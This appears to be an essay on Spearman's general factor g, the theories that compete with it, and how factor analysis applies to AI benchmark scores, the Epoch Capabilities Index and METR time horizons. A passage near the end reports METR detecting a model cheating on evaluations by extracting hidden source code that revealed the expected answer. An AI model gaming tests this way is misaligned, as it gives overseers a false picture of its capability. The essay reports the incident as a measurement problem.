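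Take three tests that all correlate at 0.6. None of them is special, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is

(1/3)(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.6) = 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2

This number, 2.2, is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the square table of all the correlations, with 1s on the diagonal. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.2/3 of it, or 73%. The other 27% comes from differences between a person's own scores, such as doing better on the first test than on the other two.

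If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Ten tests correlated at 0.6 give 64%, and three unrelated tests still give 33%, so the share means little unless we know the number of tests. For Spearman's six measures, it is about 68%.

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. In the simplest version, each score equals a·g + s, where g is an unobserved variable common to all the tests, a is the test's loading, and s is whatever is specific to that test, including luck. Two tests with the same loading then correlate at a². In the example a² is 0.6, so g accounts for 60% of the variance. The principal component accounts for 73% because it also includes some of the specific part of each test. A person's test scores determine their component score exactly but only allow an estimate of their g.

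Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that a general factor is mathematically necessary whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, so finding one adds no evidence beyond those correlations. The informative questions are how large the factor is, whether different tests give the same one, and whether it predicts anything else.

### Evidence for the factor

When large samples of people take varied tests, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, according to Kovacs and Conway. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% for the first principal component.

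The best evidence that different tests give the same factor comes from Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*. They studied 436 adults, made up of twins who had grown up apart and some of their relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which different groups of psychologists had designed with different ideas of what mental ability includes. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised visual patterns, and the third was the widely used Wechsler intelligence scale. The researchers extracted a g from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

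Earlier studies had extracted g from a single set of tests by several methods and also found near-perfect agreement. Johnson and colleagues say a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938 makes this unsurprising. When many tests all correlate positively, any two sums of them with positive weights will correlate at close to 1. Johnson and colleagues avoid this objection in their own study by comparing factors from different tests. The theorem also implies that the exact choice of weights matters little for a large set of mental tests, since most reasonable weightings will rank people in nearly the same order.

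A replication, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal tests. The g factors from different batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with a battery of only four very similar reasoning puzzles, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. A narrow set of tests evidently measures g less well.

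Krakauer also describes g as a strong predictor of educational attainment, job performance and health. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) notes that specific abilities add to these predictions. The predictions are a good reason to think g scores measure something important about people, but they don't establish that g is a cause. A credit score, for example, predicts who will repay a loan but only summarises income, debts and past behaviour.

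### Thurstone, Gardner and Carroll

About half of the variation in test scores lies outside g, and Johnson and colleagues warn against dismissing it as noise, because much of it recurs from one test battery to another. Spearman had seen a little of this himself when he found that Latin grammar and Latin translation had something in common that they did not share with French.

In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several separate "primary mental abilities". This explained why vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. He originally modelled the abilities as independent of one another, but they turned out to correlate, so researchers again needed a general factor to summarise those correlations.

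Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences went further, proposing several relatively independent intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones. The theory became popular with teachers, but the positive manifold counts against strong independence. In Spearman's table, musical ability correlates more strongly with classics than with hearing differences in pitch, though those figures come from only 22 boys. Gardner's complaint that ordinary tests omit valuable abilities is harder to answer, because a general factor in one set of tests is not evidence about an ability that none of them measures.

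John Carroll's answer has lasted best. In 1993 he published a re-analysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged abilities in three levels: many narrow skills, several broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and g at the top. Psychologists later merged his scheme with one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their AGI score.

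Horn rejected the top level, partly because he expected each battery to give a different g. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) reply that the three batteries did not. Carroll's hierarchy is still only one way to describe the data. Kovacs and Conway note that a model with correlated broad abilities and no general factor above them usually fits the data too. It has fewer restrictions, so it must fit at least as well as the hierarchy.

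### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. In a simple version of his model, the mind contains a large number N of small, independent elements, and each test uses a random half of them. A person's score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If every element has variance 1, each test has variance N/2. Two tests share about a quarter of the elements, so their covariance is N/4 and their correlation is (N/4)/(N/2), or 0.5. Ten such tests have a first component with eigenvalue 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which explains 55% of the variance. That is well within the range psychologists find in people.

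The model also reproduces Spearman's pattern. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, they correlate at √(pq), which is the product of √p and √q. These square roots behave exactly like loadings on a single factor, even though the elements are independent.

Thomson's model can even explain the agreement between batteries. Two batteries that sample widely from the same pool will both approximate the total of a person's elements, so their general factors will correlate at nearly 1. Johnson and colleagues' results are strong evidence that different batteries measure the same thing, but that thing could be a sum of thousands of parts. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that statistics alone cannot distinguish sampling from a single underlying ability.

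*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, summarises three objections to sampling theory raised by Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, though sampling theory implies that they need few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests with no obvious overlap correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to a shared pool should harm many abilities at once. These objections are fairly strong against random sampling, but they do not apply to every theory without a general ability.

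Van der Maas and colleagues propose such a theory, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They compare the mind to a lake. Water quality, plant life and fish might all be better in some lakes than in others because each supports the others, and a factor analysis would then produce a general factor of lake quality although no single ingredient caused it. Their equation for the growth of ability i is

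dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ · Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over the other abilities j

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus what the others contribute.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew every limit independently. When the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When every M was set to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. Solving the equation for this case gives xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2T)/1.05, where T is the sum of a person's 16 limits. The scores correlate because T contributes to every ability, but T is not a capacity in its own right. One person may have a high T because of good memory, and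 another because of good language skills.

The simulation shows that mutualism is possible, but its result depends heavily on how strongly the abilities help each other. By the same equation, the correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.26 if M is 0.04, and to 0.07 if M is 0.02. If M is above 1/15, or about 0.067, the abilities grow without limit. The average strength therefore has to be within a fairly narrow range, and van der Maas and colleagues chose its value rather than measuring it. Within that range, the result still holds if some abilities hinder others, and stronger links within groups of abilities produce a hierarchy like Carroll's.

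Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but the sampling is not random. They argue that most tests draw on several executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction, along with specialised processes for words, shapes or numbers. Part of their evidence comes from tests that add a distracting task to a memory task. In one, people read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. Verbal and spatial versions of these tests correlate with each other about as strongly as simple memory tests that use the same kind of material.

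The theory also fits the finding that people's slowest reactions correlate with g almost twice as strongly as their fastest ones, since lapses of attention would produce slow reactions. Kovacs and Conway ran simulations without any single general ability and still obtained data that fitted a hierarchy with g at the top. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

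### The case that g is a real capacity

Defenders of g can accept much of this. Jensen thought g was more like a property that affects every mental process, such as the speed of mental operations, and denied that it was a process itself. This view allows for brain damage that destroys a single ability, just as one bulb can break in a house where low voltage would dim every lamp. But nobody has found a property with a large enough effect. Kovacs and Conway describe the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, as a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

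Another reply appears in the title of *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). If the same few attention processes limit performance on nearly every test, it seems reasonable to call them a general capacity. The disagreement is then partly about how many parts a single capacity can have.

The theories still have different practical consequences. If g has a single cause, improving that cause should raise scores on every test. If sampling theory is correct, training should help only on tests that use the trained elements. If mutualism is correct, training one ability should gradually help the others. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) adds that under mutualism, looking for g itself in genes or the brain is useless.

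There is very strong evidence that g is a good statistical summary of human differences, but much weaker evidence that it is one causal capacity, because several mechanisms produce the same correlations and no candidate for the single cause explains much of the factor. Forecasters could accept that uncertainty if the summary worked equally well for machines.

### One population at a time

These correlations describe differences between people. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor impact, who could still reason and remember but would have no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They also give the example of John, who has a large vocabulary. The correlations support the conclusion that he is probably good at mental rotation too, but not that he uses the same general ability for both.

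The general factor, g, may not describe the difference between generations. Scores on Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns in abstract figures, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic have gained only two or three points in half a century. Yet in Johnson and colleagues' sample, vocabulary had a higher loading on g (more than 0.8) than Raven's matrices did (0.67). If later generations had more g, their vocabulary scores should have risen more than their matrices scores. Some defenders of g respond that these gains are independent of g, which would mean that test scores can rise a lot without a rise in g.

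Comparisons between species have the same difficulty. Krakauer mentions evidence for a general factor in mice, meaning that mice that do well on one task tend to do well on others. This does not show that mice and people lie on the same scale, because the two factors come from different tests and may have different causes. AI models are an even more unusual population, because developers build each one to improve on earlier ones and train many on overlapping text.

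Applying human weights to a machine's test scores always gives a combined score, but that score may not mean what it means for a person. Suppose arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate at 0.6 among people, and a machine scores four standard deviations above the human average on arithmetic and four below it on vocabulary. Its combined score is exactly average, but inferring that its vocabulary is roughly average would be badly wrong. The same score would be good evidence of a roughly average vocabulary in a person, because a gap of eight standard deviations between the two tests is about nine times the typical human gap.

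## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can apply Spearman's method to AI models with little change, replacing schoolboys with models and school subjects with benchmarks. They make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then extract components or factors from it.

### The same pattern, only stronger

An early large study, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), covered 591 models and 12 tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, puts the average correlation in their data at 0.73, and Krakauer reports that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term general "achievement" to intelligence, because the factor looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had found three factors in a smaller sample of 29 models, using 27 tasks.

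The pattern is at least as clear in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary gives a median of 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. The notes below the summary reverse these two figures, but the gap is small either way.

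Zhu used scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. An entry is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so a model can appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance.

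A share of 79% is well above the 40% to 60% typical of people, but this doesn't show that machines have more general intelligence, because the share depends on who takes the tests. If psychologists tested children from four to sixteen as one group, the older ones would do better at nearly everything. The general factor would be very large, and even shoe size would correlate with it. A table of AI models from 2019 to 2026 has the same problem, because newer models tend to do better at nearly everything.

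### How much of the factor is progress over time?

Suppose that release date affects every benchmark score, and that the scores otherwise have nothing to do with one another:

z = b·d + r

Here z is an AI model's rescaled score on a benchmark, d is its rescaled release date, b is the correlation between score and date, and r is the remainder. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their values of b. If date explains half of the variance in each score, b is about 0.71, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, and the first component explains 55% of the variance across ten benchmarks. Date produces the same correlations in this statistical model as a general ability would, as does the total of many independent elements in Thomson's model.

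Researchers can test this by estimating b for each benchmark, subtracting b·d from each score, and correlating what is left. If the benchmarks had only date in common, these correlations would be about zero.

Krakauer analyzed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, so date alone could produce correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between benchmarks. But the first component accounted for 90% of the total variance, which requires an average correlation of nearly 0.9. After Krakauer removed the date trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance.

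Zhu's result is less precise. Release date explained about half the variance in scores on the main factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu extracted three factors, and the main one's share of the variance they explained together fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of date. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data don't establish that the share fell. Zhu had decided beforehand that only a drop of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis, and reported the result as a failure. The drop was 24.1 points, enough to pass, when the analysis used one entry per model instead of one per setting.

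Model size is another possible confounder. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 freely downloadable models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against number of parameters, then subtracted the curve's prediction from each model's score. This reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

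Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, since two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. It explained 52% of the variance on one task but only 12% on another. Some of the remaining 0.48 could therefore be due to scale.

Progress over time and growth in model size clearly strengthen the general factor, but the evidence suggests that they do not fully explain it. Even among models of similar age or size, those that are ahead on one benchmark tend to be ahead on others. It is harder to interpret how much the factor weakens when the date trend is removed. Newer models are better because developers improved them, so if there is one underlying ability and it has risen steadily, removing the trend also removes much of the variation in that ability. Zhu makes the same point and adds that a leaderboard cannot separate real improvement from other effects of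 date.

### Did reasoning models weaken it?

Krakauer claims that the general factor has already passed its peak. He divided models into periods and analysed four benchmarks within each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven released over the following six months. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024 to 2025. That period began with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies beginning to specialise, after all of them had relied on larger models and more data.

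The last period contains only four models, so its figure is nearly useless. Krakauer also shuffled the scores within each benchmark at random, which removes any real correlation, to see how large a first component chance would produce. With the seven models of the preceding period, the shuffled scores gave a first component of at least 64% about one time in twenty, and chance produces even larger components with fewer models. The 64% is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none, and Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

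The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has somewhat better support, but it too compares eight models with seven. By late 2024, strong models were also scoring near the maximum on several of the four benchmarks, which could explain the fall. When most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, so the correlations shrink even if the abilities are as closely related as before.

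Zhu's data are the better guide to what happened next, because the typical model in them dates from late 2025 or after. The benchmarks are different and harder, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the first component explains 79% of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models split the general factor.

### What the first component leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for structure beyond the first component. It uses the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives every listed benchmark a similar positive weight, from 0.19 to 0.30.

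The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks that test computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to those that test vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it are all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness".

This second component is only borderline significant by the usual test. But the separation between companies' models is hard to dismiss as noise, and it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and other practical work. The calculation requires the second component to be uncorrelated with the first, so it describes what a model is good at relative to its own general level. The Claude models' scores on it therefore do not mean that they were bad at mathematics.

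Krakauer draws a stronger conclusion from a similar calculation. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He reads this as evidence of trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. When five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/4. The subtraction would therefore produce an average close to Krakauer's even if there were no trade-offs.

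With the general factor removed, scores on a benchmark of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53). These correlations suggest narrower groups of abilities below the general factor, like those in Carroll's hierarchy, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

Zhu instead tested whether the extra structure improves predictions. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank customer's request. Zhu hid one of these at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, testing each prediction on entries that weren't used to fit it. A model's plain average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden one, while three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055)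 on scores with a variance of 1. The gain was similar for the eight academic benchmarks.

These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and penalises large weights. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which predict by sorting the entries into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. The result reversed with these methods, and three factors did much worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The ridge result deserves more weight because the tree methods were less accurate to begin with and 96 entries give them little to learn from. But the advantage of three factors is still fragile, since it depends on the choice of method.

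When one work benchmark was hidden, the other three stayed among the predictors, along with a programming benchmark closely related to one of them. The extra factors may have helped partly by picking out these related benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all the work benchmarks together would have been a sharper test. For now, the plain average accounts for most of the predictive power, and the extra factors improve on it slightly.

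### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Published counts range from one to eight. The highest comes from Maimon and colleagues (2026), whose study Zhu summarises.

| Study | Models or entries | Tests | Rule for counting | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, and a target for total variance | 8 |
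| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor explains more variance than a single test does. This rule keeps factors too easily when there are many tests and few models. Random numbers in a table with 60 rows and 44 columns would typically give more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis is stricter, because it keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis kept one factor, while another standard criterion favored four.

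Parallel analysis still depends on the number of models. With Zhu's 96 entries, a second factor had to explain 13% of the variance to pass, and it explained 7.6%. The first component had left only 21% for the other eleven, so the second would have needed nearly two thirds of the remainder. With Kearns's thousands of models, the threshold for each factor was only about 6%. A study can therefore report a single factor either because there is only one or because it has too little data to detect a second. That also explains how Zhu could find one factor by this rule yet predict slightly better with three.

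The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. Adding four more arithmetic tests to a set will probably produce an arithmetic factor. Some of Kearns's tasks are very similar, such as answering questions about a table of penguins and about a list of coloured objects, which correlate at 0.93. At the other extreme, judging statements about sport correlates at only 0.11 with a logic puzzle about liars. Analysing individual questions reveals still more structure. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. It compared six structures and favoured one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers slightly better than a general factor alone.

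Kearns used data from the same public leaderboard as Hardy and colleagues, and many of its entries are modified copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that such copies make results look more precise than they are and skew the factor structure towards the largest model families. Zhu's data have a milder version of this problem because they include the same model under different settings. Removing these repeats raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

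Whether one factor dominates can depend on the scale used for the scores. When Kearns analysed raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. He then converted the scores to a scale on which a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than a gain from 50% to 55%, and the largest two factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The conversion broke up the dominant factor, since the split on the converted scores was almost the same whether or not his analysis took model size into account. Kearns argues instead that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

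For these reasons, the number of factors is not a fixed property of AI models. The studies agree much more on a less exact claim, that one dimension is far larger than the others.

### The choice of benchmarks

If every model fails a benchmark, or every model passes it, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Only tests of intermediate difficulty contribute to the general factor, and test-makers choose that difficulty based on what current models can do. Krakauer adds that developers then train their models to do well on the known benchmarks. Schoolchildren also prepare for tests, but developers can go further and redesign each new generation of models around the benchmarks.

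If developers all pursue the same twenty benchmarks and the best-funded companies make the most progress on each, the scores will correlate strongly, even if every benchmark needs a different skill and a separate team to improve it. The general factor would then measure effort and money. Controlling for release date would not remove this effect, because companies with different budgets release models in the same month.

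Missing scores narrow the selection further. Zhu left out the only benchmark in the collection that used images, because requiring it would have cut the number of complete entries from 96 to at most 66. This was sensible, but it excluded one of the abilities most likely to depart from the pattern. Epoch AI's component analysis instead filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. That keeps more benchmarks in the table, but it probably also makes the scores look more orderly than they are, because the estimates follow patterns already in the data.

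Epoch AI points out that the range of models tested can affect its pairwise comparisons of benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to a Claude model of late 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark of reading long stories covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that their order can differ from test to test. The long-story benchmark may look more distinctive only because the models it covers are more alike.

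### One ability, or many improved together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improving one does nothing for the others, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

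AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict ordinary text from the web, yet they went on to overtake specialised programs on one language task after another.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Scores could still rise broadly for years, but only on tasks that someone pays developers to work on, and only while the money lasts. In the deep world, abilities that nobody has worked on would also improve.

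The two explanations therefore predict different results on a task that no developer has prepared models for. If the deep explanation is right, models with high general scores should do well on it. If the contingent explanation is right, those scores should predict little about performance on the task, at least until developers begin to train for it. The truth may well lie in between, with skills carrying over to related tasks but not to distant ones. In that case, the correlation should weaken as tasks become less familiar.

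Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries. If skills carried over freely, much of that spending would be unnecessary. But the material could also improve a model's other skills, so the spending is not conclusive evidence.

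The unfamiliar-task test is hard to run because outsiders do not know what developers included in the training data. Famous failures are also a biased sample. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly get more attention than others.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test, though for a different purpose. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The first was Raven's matrices. In the second, the model searched for tokens hidden in boxes and had to avoid boxes already shown to be empty. The third was a card-sorting game whose rule changed without warning. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven ordinary benchmarks.

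That favours the deep explanation, or at least a lot of carry-over between tasks. But with only ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.97. The tasks may also have been somewhat familiar to the models. Psychologists have written about Raven's matrices and card sorting since the 1930s and 1940s, and keeping track of boxes resembles the long practical tasks that developers now train their models to do.

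However, when the puzzles in Raven's matrices were shown as images, scores had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09). They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's abstract puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. With so few models, the margin of error is large, and the true correlation with the benchmark average could be as high as 0.7.

GPT-5's score in the box-searching game rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture. This gives some support to a possible defense of the deep explanation, that the models reasoned well but saw badly. But if a model can reason well about a written grid and badly about a drawing of it, then its general score did not predict its ability to see, and developers will have to improve that ability separately.

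## Whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal gains

The correlations between benchmarks make it fairly reasonable to give each AI model one overall score, but they don't establish that equal differences in score are equal gains in capability. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 to 150, which looks like a modest improvement. METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase that looks much larger. To say how large the improvement was, we need to know how the intervals on each scale are defined.

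### Inside the Epoch Capabilities Index

Because a benchmark cannot separate models that all fail it or all pass it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale, and Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the index. Their formula uses the same S-shaped function σ as METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%. If the slope is 4, a model only half a unit above the difficulty should score 88%. A steep benchmark therefore separates similar models well but soon becomes too easy as models improve.

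The link function, σ, converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Psychologists use nearly the same formula in item response theory to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions from each person's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores because developers often don't release the individual answers. They acknowledge that this makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

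C, D and α are unknown at first, but scores can determine all three when models have taken some of the same benchmarks. Suppose we give an easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on it and model B scores 88%, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. On a harder benchmark, B scores 50%, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. A's capability is one unit below that difficulty and A scores 27%, so the benchmark's slope is 1. A third model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 73% must have a capability of 3, and we can compare it with A and B even though it never took the easy benchmark.

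Real scores are noisier and have many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors, with a mild penalty on large values. The fitted formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Its errors partly depend on which company made the model. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about recognising places in pictures, which fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found.

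The capability scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of ambiguous references in sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. According to Epoch AI's guide to the public index, that index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The change is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so although 150 is 15% more than 130, GPT-5 can't be called 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that basis.

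In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, the highest at the time and 17 points above GPT-5. A model's score can change slightly even when its own results don't, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive.

### How METR turns human time into a scale

METR's formula for the chance of success, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), has the same structure, with the logarithm of the model's horizon, log h, in place of capability and the logarithm of the human working time, log t, in place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the scores of AI models. METR also fits a separate slope β for each model, whereas the index has a slope for each benchmark.

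For most tasks, METR sets the human time at the geometric mean of the times professionals took on successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, because 60 is twice 30 and half of 120.

With natural logarithms in the formula, the curve that gives the 50% horizon, h, also gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and half of h if β is 2. Real success is patchier than the curve suggests. METR reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

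The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15, and moved its tests to different software. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. Most of the shift came from the change in tasks rather than the software, and METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

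Long tasks are the weakest part of the collection. The new version has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating then made the measurements much less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

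| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a ratio nearly as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4 on METR's original tasks. METR instead judged the model by other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

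METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five demanding tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, according to Newsroom America, it extended the time-horizon collection with tasks that take people far longer. These should allow the tests to measure longer time horizons, but combining them with the old tasks requires human completion times that are comparable across both sets.

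### Converting one scale into the other

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts METR's horizons fairly well:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula must give the horizon in minutes. With GPT-4's capability of 1.60, the exponent is 1.32 and the horizon is 3.8, which is close to METR's measurements in minutes but would be far too long in hours. The table compares the formula's results, in minutes, with METR's values from before and after the change of tasks.

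| Model | C | Formula | METR, original tasks | METR, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

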